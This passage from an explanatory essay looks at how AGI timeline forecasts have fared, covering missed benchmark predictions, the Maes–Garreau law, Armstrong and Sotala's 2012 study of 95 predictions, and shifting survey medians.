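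On narrower questions, forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could write passable ones by the end of 2022. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of a set of difficult mathematics problems, but it solved 50 percent. They also expected a score of 57 percent on the MMLU exam, but the Chinchilla model scored about 10 points higher.

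The same thing happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

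These misses are a reason to move the dates for AGI earlier, though perhaps not by much, because benchmarks mostly contain problems whose answers a program can check. METR's time horizons, on which many forecasts of early AGI rely, are also based mostly on such problems. Forecasters who underestimated progress in competition mathematics may not have underestimated progress in nursing, repairing a roof or choosing research questions.

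Some critics suspect that forecasters predict what they hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that several colleagues expected people to be able to upload their minds into computers at about the time they themselves would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045.

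In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether forecasters predict human-level AI within their own lifetimes because they want to see it. They collected 95 predictions made since 1950 and compared each date with the forecaster's expected lifespan. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' likely deaths, so this wish does not explain them.

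Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. A date that far off is close enough to interest people but too distant to check soon. Experts chose this range about as often as non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

The latest AI Impacts median fits this pattern, since 2042 was 18 years away when researchers answered. But in 2016, the median answer to the same question was 45 years away. The predicted date moved 19 years earlier in eight years, whereas it would have moved later if researchers were just repeating a guess of about twenty years. This suggests that they were responding to what the models could do.

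A single forecaster's uncertainty can be as large as the disagreement between surveys. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He then allows for a further delay, with a median of ten years, before AI actually does half of that work. So even with an early median for AGI, widespread change could come well before 2050 or well after it.
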